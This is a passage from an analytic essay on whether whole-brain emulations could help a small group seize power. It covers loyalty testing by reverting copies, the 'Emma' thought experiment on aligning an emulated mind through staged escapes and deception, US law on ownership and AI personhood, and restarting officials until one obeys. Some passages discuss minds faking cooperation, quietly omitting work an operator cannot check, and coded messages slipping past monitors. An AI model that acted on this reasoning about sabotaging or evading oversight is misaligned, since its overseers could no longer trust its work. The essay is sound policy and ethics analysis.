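An operator can revert an emulation after each test, so, unlike a person, it meets each trap with no memory of the others. Suppose the operator stages 3,000 varied temptations and the copies resist them all. If the trials are independent, the operator can be 95% confident that the chance of betrayal per temptation is below 1 in 1,000. Yet an office that runs 2,400 copies a day could still see two betrayals daily if each copy met a similar temptation. The trials would also not be fully independent, because copies of one person share the same blind spots. An argument that persuaded one copy to disobey might persuade hundreds.

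Reversion also cannot remove what the template knew before the scan. An emulation of someone who had read about staged tests would suspect that any convenient chance to escape was fake. That suspicion would make the tests less informative, but it could also keep deployed copies obedient, because they could never be sure that an opportunity was real. Whether they would refuse an illegitimate order is a separate question.

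Replacing copies before their values drift works much better for some jobs than others. A copy that runs for an hour can judge an application or check a camera feed, but it can't run a ministry, which takes months of remembered conversations and working relationships. The operator would have to let its most powerful copies run long enough that their values could drift, and disloyalty in those copies would do the most damage.

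Shulman imagines an army, a bureaucracy and a police force staffed by billions of emulated minds copied from tested saved states, with perhaps one copy to watch each of the other residents. He notes that such a force could uphold a liberal constitution as easily as a permanent tyranny. If each copy drew a megawatt, the watchers for a country of ten million would use about three times as much electricity as the whole world generates, so this would have to wait until emulation uses much less power. For an early project, a few hundred copies in powerful positions is a more realistic worry.

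### Abuse without evidence

Hanson warned in 1994 that someone could torture an uploaded mind and leave no direct physical evidence. If the operator then reverted the mind to its state before the torture, the victim would not remember it either. The only traces might be the operator's own records and the electricity bill. An inspector could interview every emulation in the building and find them all healthy, cheerful and unaware that they had been tortured.

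He also warned that pirates who stole one copy of an upload might make millions more and torture them into working as slaves in secret. He expected this to make uploads rather paranoid. Some might prefer physical bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct if anyone broke in. The number of slaves would depend on hardware, though, and a million would be hard to hide. Even on Hanson's low estimate of computing needs, about a kilowatt per emulation, they would use a gigawatt, as much as the largest AI data centre.

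A thief who stole a single copy of an emulated defence minister could extract her secrets by questioning it repeatedly and restarting it whenever it became suspicious. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) leave open whether anyone can keep the computers that run emulations secure.

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, explains more generally what makes emulations vulnerable. Anyone with access to the system can erase or change their mental states. Their survival depends on hardware they may not control, and someone could copy them without their knowledge. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, builds on this with a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, under which B is vulnerable to A if B lacks something it needs to flourish, can get it only from A, and A is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, so B is less vulnerable if there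 are more independent suppliers, if the thing matters less, or if rules limit A's discretion.

An emulation with a single operator is about as vulnerable as possible, because it needs computing to exist, has only one supplier, and can be switched off by that supplier. Chomanski compares its position to that of a very small child, except that the emulation would have an adult's mind and could remain in this position for its whole life. He concludes that protecting emulations depends more on institutions than on operators' good character, and he favours several competing protectors over one central one. Present law provides little basis for such protection.

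### Emma

Bradley and Saad tell the story of Emma to show how an organisation with good intentions might use nearly all of these powers. In 2080, a non-profit called OpenMind builds her from the scans of thousands of volunteers. She starts as an average of many brains, so she is not strictly an emulation of one person. For the equivalent of several million years, her mind barely works. She then spends roughly another million in states like dreaming or psychosis before she can think coherently.

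OpenMind then starts to align her, which in AI research means making a system's goals match those its makers intend. It lets her believe she has escaped, and watches whether she copies herself or attacks her enemies. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. It makes her feel fear or stress whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. It puts her through betrayal and bereavement to check that her goals stay the same, and makes her averse to examining her own values. It finds that she does office work best when she believes she has just had a nap after a nice holiday. Eventually OpenMind sells her widely, with special editions for militaries and totalitarian regimes.

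Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in OpenMind's treatment of Emma: it wrongfully creates, destroys, hurts, deceives, brainwashes, spies on, exploits, confines, stunts and disenfranchises her. They argue that making an emulated mind safe would probably require several of these wrongs, though they do not predict that a typical emulation would suffer all ten. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating one until someone finds a better way. They think this presumption holds even if there is only a 1% chance that Emma has interests comparable to a human's.

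OpenMind might reply that if it slowed down, a less scrupulous rival would win. Bradley and Saad answer that if every company reasoned this way, together they would create the race each uses as an excuse. Asking for Emma's consent does not help much either, since OpenMind manufactured her opinions. A template could at least agree before the scan, which Emma never could, but it is hard to see how anyone could give informed consent to millions of years of deception.

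In the story, OpenMind has abilities that a first project would probably lack. Its software can edit Emma's mind precisely, removing an unwanted pattern of thought and leaving the rest intact. One stage of her training takes 10 million subjective years in just under two calendar years. At a megawatt per emulation, this stage alone would use more electricity than the world now generates. Computers may be far better by 2080, but nobody could treat the first emulation this way with current hardware.

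The most worrying part of the story, as far as power is concerned, is that OpenMind has good motives. Safety regulations require much of the testing. By the time Emma is ready for sale, OpenMind has tested tools for finding out what a mind would do if it were free and for changing what it would do. Anyone who took control of OpenMind would also get those tools.

### Would an operator keep whole people at all?

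If an operator could edit minds this freely, it might have no reason to run whole people. The main contributor to the forum thread *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* imagines a "Boss" who wants more output, more focus and fewer protesters. The Boss would prefer purpose-built neural parts, which need no holidays and, if they are not persons, create no ethical obligations. Alexander, quoted in Hanson's *Alexander on Age of Em*, expects companies to end up with emulations "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman".

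Hanson replies that this underrates the parts of a mind that seem useless. Breaks make people more productive even when they are already motivated. A wandering mind notices problems that a focused one misses, and workers who ignore office politics often lose out to those who attend to it. He expects operators to repair and repurpose existing parts of the mind rather than throw them away. Bradley and Saad similarly argue that disabling Emma's pain centre might spare her some suffering but would probably impair her ability to function.

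One of Hanson's readers made the good counter-argument that nobody has to design a new mind from scratch. If someone finds an edit that lets an emulation do the same work with 10% less computing, copies of that version can take over a whole industry, and the profits pay for the next edit. Many small edits could eventually remove most of a person without anyone having planned it.

Nobody knows whether an operator could go that far. According to the forum thread, it depends partly on whether a piece of brain can do useful work on its own and whether the rest still works without it. People often function after a small stroke, so some cuts must be survivable, but finding the right ones would take the same long programme of trials as editing loyalties. Until an operator had finished those trials, it could rely only on emulations of whole people, and a lead over rivals would matter most in those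 first years.

The objection is stronger for routine work than for positions of trust. An operator can check whether a trimmed-down clerk still processes applications correctly. It is much harder to check whether a trimmed-down general still has the judgement that made him worth copying, because the situations that call for it are rare and unlike one another. If operators solved that problem, the argument would no longer involve emulated workers, but power would still be concentrated, because the operator's staff would include nobody who could object.

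## Who would own a scan and a running mind under present law?

Under current American law, a company that scanned a volunteer's brain would control almost everything the scan produced, and the emulation would have no clear rights. No court has dealt with an emulation, so this conclusion comes from applying rulings and statutes about cell lines, headsets and chatbots.

Suppose Nora, a senior tax official in California, is dying of cancer. She signs a form that lets a company preserve and slice her brain, build an emulation from the images and hire it out to clients. If she is alive when the technicians start, they will kill her, and a victim's consent is generally no defence to homicide. California's assisted-dying law would not protect them, because it covers only patients who take the prescribed drugs themselves. A careful company would therefore wait for her to die and start preserving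 her brain within minutes.

### The brain and the images

In 1976 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, removed John Moore's spleen to treat his leukaemia. One of them then developed a valuable cell line from it without telling him. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court held that Moore could sue his doctor for hiding a financial interest, but that he had no property claim to the cells once they left his body. The court also considered the patented cell line legally distinct from the cells it came from.

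Both points would help Nora's company. It told her what it planned to do, and a computer model differs from a brain even more than a cell line differs from a spleen. In *Washington University v. Catalona* (2007), a federal appeals court refused to let patients transfer their donated samples to a surgeon's new employer. If other courts followed that ruling, Nora's family couldn't move her tissue to a competitor either.

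The best-known dispute over human tissue did not establish who owns it. In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins took cancer cells from Henrietta Lacks without her knowledge, and laboratories have grown them ever since. Her estate sued Thermo Fisher, a company that sold products made from the cells, and they settled on confidential terms in 2023. The settlement does not bind other courts, and Nora's estate would have a weaker case than Lacks's because Nora agreed to the scan.

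Privacy law looks more promising. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells brain-reading headsets, to delete its recordings of former senator Guido Girardi's brain activity. The court ruled that Emotiv could not keep them for research, even in anonymous form, without his specific consent.

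Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed similar rules in 2025. California's definition covers information from measuring the activity of a consumer's nervous system. Nora's scan measures no activity, because her brain is dead and the microscopes photograph its structure. California's law could therefore fail to cover a map of her entire brain, even though it protects ten minutes of recordings from a headset. Colorado's wider category of "biological data" includes the body's neural properties, so it might cover the map, but only if the company used the map to identify her.

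Nora's death creates another gap, because these laws protect consumers and none clearly lets anyone demand deletion on behalf of a consumer who has died. The European Union's main privacy law doesn't cover the dead, though member states may add their own rules. If an American court let the emulation exercise Nora's right to deletion in her place, the emulation could ask the company to delete her data, including the emulation itself.

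In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology that urges governments to protect mental privacy. It isn't binding, so Nora's heirs couldn't sue under it.

That leaves the consent form. In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) discuss AI models of a particular person, built from sources such as emails and therapy notes. They argue that someone who agrees to data processing has not agreed to be modelled or simulated, and they would require separate permission for each use. Nora's form could likewise require separate permission for copying, editing, reversion and each kind of client. If the company broke a term, her estate could sue for breach of contract. But the estate might have lost no money, and the emulation that suffered was never a party to the contract.

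### The model

American copyright protects original expression, not facts. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect the listings in a telephone directory, however much work had gone into collecting them. A record of which of Nora's neurons connect to which others looks a lot like a directory. Copyright would cover the program that runs the model, because programmers wrote it, and the company would own that copyright. In the EU, the connectome might qualify for a separate database right, which protects investment in collecting data and lasts 15 years.

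The company would mostly depend on trade secret law to protect the connectome itself. This law covers information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Someone who stole a copy of Nora could go to prison for stealing a trade secret, though probably not for kidnapping. The secrecy requirement also gives the company a legal reason to isolate her, since an emulation free to talk to anyone could reveal how the company works.

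Nora's heirs might have one more claim. According to a law tracker kept by the firm Orrick, Tennessee gives every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. That right can pass to heirs, who could object if the company let an emulation speak publicly in Nora's voice without permission. Their objection would be much weaker if the emulation only worked on tax files and never spoke.

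### Why slavery and murder laws might not help

The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans slavery without defining who can be a slave. In 2011 an animal-rights group asked a federal court in San Diego to free five orcas from SeaWorld, and the judge dismissed the case the following year because the amendment applies only to persons. An emulation of Nora has a better argument than an orca because it can object in English and remembers being someone the amendment protected. But a judge would still have to accept it as a person before considering whether the company had enslaved it.

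Murder law has the same limit. California defines murder as the unlawful killing of a human being or a fetus, so deleting the emulation would be murder only if a court counted it as a human being. The emulation could not easily claim to be Nora, because American law treats someone as dead when their whole brain has irreversibly stopped working, and technicians have cut hers into slices. The technicians could go to prison if they started cutting ten minutes before she was legally dead, but an operator who later deleted every copy of the emulation might not have committed a crime.

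Legal personhood might not be enough to protect the emulation either. A corporation is a legal person, yet shareholders own it and can dissolve it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) separates this fictional personhood from the kind that carries fundamental rights, which the emulation would need. The paper also cites a survey of court decisions that found little support among American judges for extending the fictional kind.

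### Would bans on AI personhood cover an emulated human?

Since 2022, legislators in 12 US states have introduced bills to rule out legal personhood for AI, declare that AI cannot be conscious, or both. According to Alexander and Caviola's *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), four states have enacted such laws: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. AI systems had no rights in those states before, so the laws' main effect is to stop judges from recognising any.

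The states' wording differs enough to matter for Nora. Idaho's statute, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, is among the rules on who can be a party to a lawsuit. Utah's list of excluded entities, in Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), ranges from AI to weather. According to FastDemocracy's summary, Tennessee's measure changes the meaning of "person" throughout the state's code. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is still a bill.

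| State | Relevant wording | Does it cover an emulated human? |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho (2022) | no personhood for "artificial intelligence" or "inanimate objects" | Probably |
| Utah (2024) | no government body may "grant" or "recognize" personhood in either | Probably |
| Tennessee (2026) | "person" excludes "a software program" and "any type of machine" | Yes, in state statutes |
| Ohio (bill) | AI is any software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" | Yes |

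Utah leaves the most room for argument. The Utah Code (2026) defines "land" and "body of water" but not artificial intelligence. Nora's lawyer could say that nobody designed her mind, so it isn't artificial, and that calling it inanimate assumes the point in dispute. The state could reply that Utah defines a human being as a member of the species Homo sapiens, and that a program has no cells or parents. The state would probably win. The law counts courts as government bodies, so a sympathetic judge could not easily make an exception. Corporate-style status wouldn't avoid the ban, because "legal personhood" in the Utah Code (2024) includes the rights of persons other than individuals.

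Tennessee's law would be harder to get around. The original bill defined a natural person as a living member of Homo sapiens, but the Senate replaced the whole text with the shorter exclusion, according to LegiList's *SB 837*. The new version is worse for an emulation because it names software. Tennessee defines criminal homicide as the unlawful killing of "another person", so on a plain reading, deleting her there would not be homicide.

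Ohio's bill would go further and give the company a duty to control her. It defines an owner as anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates an AI system, and it requires owners to maintain "proper oversight and control measures". Anything the emulation earned would belong to the person responsible for it. But the bill would void any appointment of an AI system as an officer or director, so a group that wanted to fill company boards with copies of one loyal person would have to use human front men.

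The federal Constitution overrides these statutes, so the state bans would be invalid if a federal court held that an emulated human was a person under the Thirteenth or Fourteenth Amendment. Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) already challenges Utah's law as vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). That article's author, Tony Rost, complains that no state has included an expiry date or a scientific review. He suggests that the bans expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. That might suit emulation, since the facts could change in ten years.

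One argument against giving emulations all the rights of citizens is that a company could create huge numbers of digital persons with a right to vote, as Alexander and Caviola point out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that digital people will have no legal protection by default, but it also warns that some rights could make a takeover easier. If every copy of Nora could vote and the company could edit or revert her, the company would control those votes. A right not to be tortured or deleted doesn't create this danger, so it would make sense to grant protections first and political power much later, if at all.

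### Who would enforce the protections?

Chomanski compares creating an emulation to accepting a genie's offer. The genie would turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life, and would also implant a device that lets a man named Balthasar alter the child's personality or kill it by pressing a button. Balthasar could accept if everyone could be relied on to act justly, and should refuse if everyone enjoyed cruelty. Real people are somewhere in between, so whether it is right to create an emulation depends on what stops its makers from abusing it. But regulators and inspectors are also ordinary people, who may be selfish or ignorant.

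Chomanski doubts the usual solutions for that reason. Licences to create emulations would be worth a lot of money, so interest groups would try to capture the office that issued them. Child protection is a discouraging model, since several studies he cites found that mandatory reporting and official investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. He also finds little solid evidence that medical ethics boards protect research subjects. Sandberg has proposed that emulations should own the hardware they run on, since it is in effect their body, but Chomanski replies that someone would still have to enforce that ownership. Citizens of a democracy could challenge bad rules, but he doubts that many voters would bother.

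Chomanski prefers to let emulations choose who protects them. They could spend part of their wages on a protection agency and switch to another if it treated them badly. Agencies would watch for abuse because every mistreated emulation would be a potential customer. Emulations might also choose their citizenship, so governments would compete for their taxes. He calls these proposals schematic. He also admits that governments might instead compete to attract emulation companies by weakening their definition of abuse, and he doesn't know how to solve this problem.

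The incentives are attractive, but the scheme assumes much that Nora's emulation lacks. To hire an agency, the emulation must be able to earn money, sign contracts and leave. Utah's law seems to rule out the first two, and the emulation can leave only if the company sends the emulation's data elsewhere. The company could also secretly keep a copy, and the emulation that left might never find out. If only one company had working emulation software, the emulation would have nowhere to go.

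Chomanski has two other suggestions that depend less on the emulation's legal status. The first is that people could hire an agency before the scan, if emulation preserved personal identity. Nora could do this even if it didn't, because she can sign contracts while she is alive, and she could leave money for someone to enforce the agreement. American states already let people set up trusts to look after their pets. Chomanski also suggests letting outsiders sue over the abuse of emulated animals and keep some of the damages. A legislature could extend that to emulated humans without calling them persons. Plaintiffs would then profit from abuse, which he admits is a perverse incentive.

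### Abuse on private servers

All these protections fail if nobody knows the emulation exists. Someone with a private server could copy Nora and do anything to her, and she would have no way to call for help. Chomanski answers that secrecy would be a problem under any system, that emulation takes staff and resources, and that agencies could monitor energy use to find hidden laboratories. This is a good answer for the first emulation project, which would need thousands of microscopes and many employees, but it is much weaker once a finished mind can leak. If emulation needs little computing, a single stolen copy might use no more power than a large office building. Inspection and encryption might help, but only on machines inspectors know about.

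Rights may last only while their holders can force a government to respect them. Biological citizens can strike, riot or overthrow a government, but an emulation running on someone else's computer can be switched off by the computer's owner. A government might protect emulations at first and then, over decades, give in to the companies that run them.

This is too pessimistic as a general rule. Young children can't revolt, and most countries protect them anyway, if imperfectly. But children have parents who vote, and voters were once children themselves. Laboratory animals are a more worrying comparison. Chomanski notes that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that researchers use most, so the law leaves out the animals whose protection would burden researchers most. An emulated Nora could at least argue her case, and some voters might have known her when she was alive. Anonymous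 copies that clients never met would have fewer allies, and an operator could keep most copies anonymous and away from clients.

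## Could emulated people refuse illegitimate orders?

An illegitimate order is one that breaks the law or constitution binding the person who gives it. An emulated official could refuse such an order for the same reasons as the person she was copied from, because an accurate copy would have that person's conscience as well as her skills. But her refusal would probably achieve much less, because the operator could restart her from a saved state, ask again in different words, and keep whichever copy agreed.

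Biological people can refuse an order most effectively when they understand it, are hard to replace, can talk to others who might also refuse, and have somewhere to go afterwards.

### Moscow, August 1991

All of this was true of the soldiers who helped to end the Soviet coup of August 1991. A group of senior officials, including the head of the KGB and the defence minister, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building, and tens of thousands of people came to protect it. The plotters wanted Alpha, the KGB's elite assault unit, to storm the building on the second night with paratrooper support. Alpha's officers looked at the building and the crowd, concluded that an assault would kill a great many civilians, and declined. No attack took place,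 and the coup collapsed the next day.

The officers could see whom they would be killing. The plotters had few other units that could do the job and no time to train one. Commanders in different services were talking to each other and to Yeltsin's side. Yeltsin had also declared the coup illegal, so an officer who disobeyed the plotters could say he was obeying an elected president. Most of the detail comes from participants who spoke after the coup had failed, when it was to their advantage to have refused, so their accounts of who refused first deserve some suspicion.

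### What Milgram's experiments add

One coup can't show how much each circumstance matters. The psychologist Stanley Milgram varied some of them at Yale in 1961 and 1962. He recruited members of the public as "teachers" and told them to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock for each wrong answer, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. When a teacher hesitated, an experimenter told him to continue. In the first version, 26 of 40 teachers continued to 450 volts.

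Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 in which obedience meant going to 450 volts, and found that 323 of 740 people (44%) had done so. The rate depended heavily on the set-up.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, silent | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in another room, crying out | 25 of 40 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
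| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Two other teachers refuse | 4 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree | 4 of 20 |

Later studies have mostly found high obedience too. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, a Polish replication that stopped at the tenth button, 35 of 40 participants pressed all ten. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar orders volunteers to give real but mild shocks. She reported in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021) that only 27 of about 800 had disobeyed her.

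Critics have disputed Milgram's methods and the lesson he drew. Haslam and colleagues note that his experimenter often went beyond the four scripted prompts. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) argues that Milgram tuned the procedure to produce high obedience and that he and others then reported it selectively. His groups were also small, and the experiments didn't involve a threat to constitutional government. We therefore can't use them to estimate how many officials would support a coup, but they are decent evidence that people refuse more often when they can see the victim, when others refuse, and when authorities disagree. If emulated people ran on somebody else's computer, its operator would control all three conditions.

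### What an operator could take away

An emulated drone pilot knows about a flight only what the operator shows her. The operator could tell her that it is an exercise when the drone and its missiles are real. The operator could also divide a crime into routine tasks, so that one copy compiles addresses, another plans routes and a third fills in warrants. Each copy would be in much the same position as the "teachers" in Milgram's obedience experiments who only read out questions while someone else gave the shocks, of whom 37 in 40 continued to the end. Human organisations divide work this way too, but their employees can learn from the news after work what they may have contributed to.

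An operator could also tell an emulation that her orders serve a good cause. According to *Engaged followership and toxic science*, 11 of 46 participants in Milgram's experiments said in interviews, without prompting, that they had continued because they believed the experiment was important. Someone who controls everything an emulation reads could give her a stronger reason to obey than the progress of psychology. But lies do more damage in senior jobs, because a minister who believes a false account of the country will govern it badly.

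Resignation would also lose most of its effect. The Moscow plotters had no second Alpha unit, whereas an operator with a saved state could load another officer with identical training in minutes. The operator would also keep everything an emulated official knew when she was last saved, while a human official who quits takes her knowledge with her.

Isolation may have an even larger effect. In Milgram's experiments, the number of participants who obeyed fell from 25 in 40 to 4 in 40 when two companions refused to continue. An operator could delete each copy that objected and revert any copy that had seen it happen, so no new copy would know that anyone had refused before. Shulman suggests that emulated inspectors policing a treaty should exchange only short, public messages, which would make it hard to hide coded ones. An operator could impose the same rule on its own staff, though they would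 struggle to run a ministry that way.

An emulation can't leave, so after refusing an order it usually has to wait for the operator's response, which could be deletion. That threat might not frighten every emulation, however. Shulman points out that a soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do it a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life's projects. A copy with that attitude would be just as hard to threaten with deletion if she turned against the operator.

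### Asking sixty times

Milgram's experimenter had to prod one woman 26 times before she gave in, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Psych, Lies, and Audiotape*. She could remember the earlier prods, which might have made her angrier or more stubborn. An emulation reverted to an earlier state after each refusal would hear every request as if it were the first.

Suppose an emulated general refuses an order with probability r each time, and the operator restarts her n times. If the trials are independent, then:

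P(at least one copy complies) = 1 − r^n

If an emulated person refused an order 95% of the time, an operator who made 60 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of getting at least one yes. The chance would reach even odds by the fourteenth attempt. If each conversation took ten minutes, all 60 would take ten hours on one set of machines, or ten minutes on 60 sets. For someone who refused 99% of the time, the operator would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of a yes. At 99.9%, it would take about 3,000.

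Saving weakens refusal even more when a plan has several steps. Suppose a plot requires the general to agree to ten successively worse things, each of which she would refuse 95% of the time. A plotter who got one chance at each would succeed about once in ten trillion tries. An operator who could save her after every yes and return to that point after every no would need about 20 attempts per step on average, or 200 in all. The operator would then have a saved general who had already agreed to everything, and could make as many copies of her as its computers could hold.

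The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the copies answer independently, because copies of one saved state start out identical. If the software runs deterministically, copies given the same inputs will give the same answer, so asking sixty times would be no better than asking once. To get a different answer, the operator would have to change something, such as the wording, the supposed emergency or the person giving the order.

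Even then, a refusal rate of 95% can mean different things. Suppose nine out of ten generals would never comply and the tenth would comply half the time. On average they refuse 95% of the time, but sixty restarts would succeed with only one general in ten. A person who refuses because she has thought the matter through and won't overthrow a parliament is very different from one who refuses unless she is tired or scared.

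Attempts can also fail to be independent in a way that helps the operator, who remembers every conversation while the emulation remembers none. If she objects that the order lacks a judge's signature, the operator can show the next copy a forged one. Suppose each refusal raises the next copy's chance of complying by one percentage point, starting from 5%. The operator would then have a 95% chance of success within 20 attempts, instead of the 59 needed if the chance stayed at 5%.

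Getting one copy to agree is most useful when the task is a single act, such as revealing a password or signing an order. If the job lasts for months, the copy that agreed will have time to change her mind. Reverting a copy that refused also cannot take back a warning she has already sent to a journalist.

### When every order might be a test

Emulations who suspect that an order is only a loyalty test could become more obedient or less, depending on what they think the right answer is and why they would refuse.

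An emulation who weighs consequences might receive an order that would kill 100 people if it were real, but know that the operator stages 99 such orders for every real one. The expected toll of obeying is then one death. If she would be deleted for refusing in either case, the tests reduce the expected harm of obeying a hundredfold but leave the punishment for refusing the same. They would not change the decision of someone who refuses such orders even in an exercise.

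The closest human evidence, from Milgram's obedience experiments, suggests that people find harmful orders easier to follow when they doubt the harm is real. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2019) used an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant and found that in 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who didn't. In recordings, most obedient participants justified continuing by saying they thought the learner was not really being harmed, according to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims*.

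Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris disagree. In Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, they report that their own reanalysis of Milgram's data found very similar levels of belief that the shocks were real among obedient and disobedient participants. They also ask why people would have been so distressed if they knew the shocks were fake. Some participants may have claimed to have doubted because they were ashamed of what they had done. The effect of doubt therefore remains uncertain. Emulated people might also fear being deleted if they refused, whereas Milgram's participants knew they faced no comparable threat.

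Tests could also encourage refusal. If a court or parliament regularly sent emulated officers illegal orders and removed those who obeyed, an officer who received a real one would have a selfish reason to refuse it as well as a moral one. But this only works if the court or parliament has access to the emulations and the operator can't secretly run its own tests and remove those who refuse.

### Would reading minds add much?

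In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* (2021), Hanson argues that people exaggerate how much emulation would help a dictator. He observes that governments fall when enough people with military power coordinate against them. Totalitarian governments prevent this by controlling schools and news, planting spies, and watching their own officials even more closely than everyone else. With emulations, an operator could also read the surface of a mind and delete local copies. Hanson doubts that this adds much for a government that can already hear everything people say, control what they learn, and kill them as long as they are disorganised. Rebels could talk indirectly, in ways that shallow mind reading would miss, and lazy, corrupt or rebellious enforcers might help them.

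Hanson adds that control puts a society at a disadvantage. Rulers have to pay spies, and restricting news makes people worse at their jobs, so societies without such controls tend to win. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had worried that a government of digital people could survive for billions of years by resetting their virtual world whenever it risked losing power. Hanson replies that emulations in a competitive economy would do nearly all the useful work. If a government replaced them with copies from generations ago, those copies would know how to work only in a world that no longer existed.

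A comment under the post, apparently by Karnofsky, suggests resetting the minds but keeping their research results, so that less would be lost. Hanson makes a large exception for a world government, or a place so easy to defend that it could ignore its competitors, and says he does worry about those.

Hanson's argument seems strongest for a large society of emulations that trades with others. A first project with a few hundred copies could control them more easily, since they might have no emulated outsiders to talk to and the project would need to keep control only until it had won. Hanson also compares surveillance with mind reading and deletion, but not with copying a suspect and questioning the copy in secret, which is probably the more useful power. Talking indirectly protects rebels from eavesdroppers, but it protects them less from someone who can repeatedly question a copy of a rebel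 about what she meant.

### Work that the operator cannot check

An emulation that expects to lose an open argument could pretend to cooperate. For example, an emulated tax official ordered to list everyone who gives money to the opposition might leave out one name in ten. The operator could give the same job to a second copy and compare the lists, but both copies might leave out the same names without communicating, because they reason alike. Resetting the copies to an earlier state wouldn't help much, since they would have the same conscience and could make the same decision. A copy of somebody else would be a better check, so an operator with a scan of only one person would be the easiest to fool.

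Lists are fairly easy to verify, but advice on whether the army will obey or how a foreign government will react is much harder to verify, and a group seizing power would depend on it. Emulations that run faster than humans are also harder to check. Peter McCluskey, commenting on one of Caplan's posts about emulated slaves, calculated that if human owners checked on fast emulations once a day, the emulations would experience three or four years between checks, and top managers might experience millennia. Ten times human speed is more plausible on current computers, and emulations would still experience ten days between daily checks. The operator could have other emulations do the checking, but it would then have to trust them.

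### Would operators simply choose docile people?

This assumes that the operator has copied someone who might object. In a 2016 review of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, his colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, argued that an operator would have no reason to do so. He asked why employers would not copy the most "robot-like" people they could find, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. He also expected owners to use threats of pain and death, citing Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed to build a bomb.

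In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labour, and that nobody gets careful or creative work out of the world's most productive people by torturing them. Caplan (2016) answered that the research on motivation covers workers who can quit, and that terror works well on those who can't, even in complex jobs. In his view, the Soviet and Nazi labour camps were unproductive because their main aim was to crush enemies.

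Hanson then read up on slavery and concluded, in *The Future of Slavery*, that owners relied most on pain in work such as rowing galleys and picking cotton. They gave skilled and domestic slaves more discretion, and sometimes income of their own, because those slaves had more chances to sabotage their work and their motivation mattered more. He found no data on docility in his review of slave prices, though a guarantee that a slave would not run away raised the price. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, Bradley Hansen (2016) objected that some of the review's statements were wrong and others debatable, so the review isn't firm evidence for either side.

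In July, Caplan set out his case in five steps. Most humans would not regard emulations as human, and emulations would not count as human under the law. Humans would choose whose brains to copy and what conditions the copies lived in. Apart from law and morality, the only selfish reason not to enslave a worker is not knowing what the worker can do. An owner of emulations could find out by giving a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, and then demand the same output from the rest. Since owners would breed emulations for docility, like farm animals, there would be little danger of organised rebellion. Caplan doesn't think emulations would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome.

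Hanson raised a practical problem with the second step in *Caplan Debate Status*. He argued that the first scans would destroy the brain, so either the first people scanned expect decent treatment or someone kills them against their will. Hanson and Caplan also disagreed about why an owner would want docility. Caplan said it saves the expense of torturing people into compliance. Hanson replied in *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility could be such a high priority only if rebellions were frequent and costly, and that free workers would then have a big advantage over slaves.

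Hanson's argument is stronger as a forecast for a whole economy, where most jobs need some initiative and employers compete. A group planning a coup would accept a colonel who was 20% less imaginative if he would obey an order to arrest the supreme court. Hanson also concedes that if the law allowed slavery, one productive slave would be enough to fill a whole sector with copies. Similarly, the plotters need only one competent officer who is obedient and agrees to be scanned. A fanatical supporter of their leader might volunteer, without the need for threats or sixty restarts.

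Copying also multiplies firm refusals. If every officer in a department is a copy of someone who would refuse to fire on a crowd whatever the operator told them, the whole department will refuse, and plotters won't find a more willing officer within it. A constitutional government could look for such people before anyone scanned them, and perhaps give their copies keys that the operator needs. To carry out a coup, the operator would have to edit the copies' minds or scan someone else.

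## Could copied experts replace the cooperation that rulers need?

Copies of a few skilled people could do much of a government's desk work, so a ruler with enough computers would need fewer willing officials. The copies would be less useful for physical work, or for work that depends on local contacts or supplies from other people.

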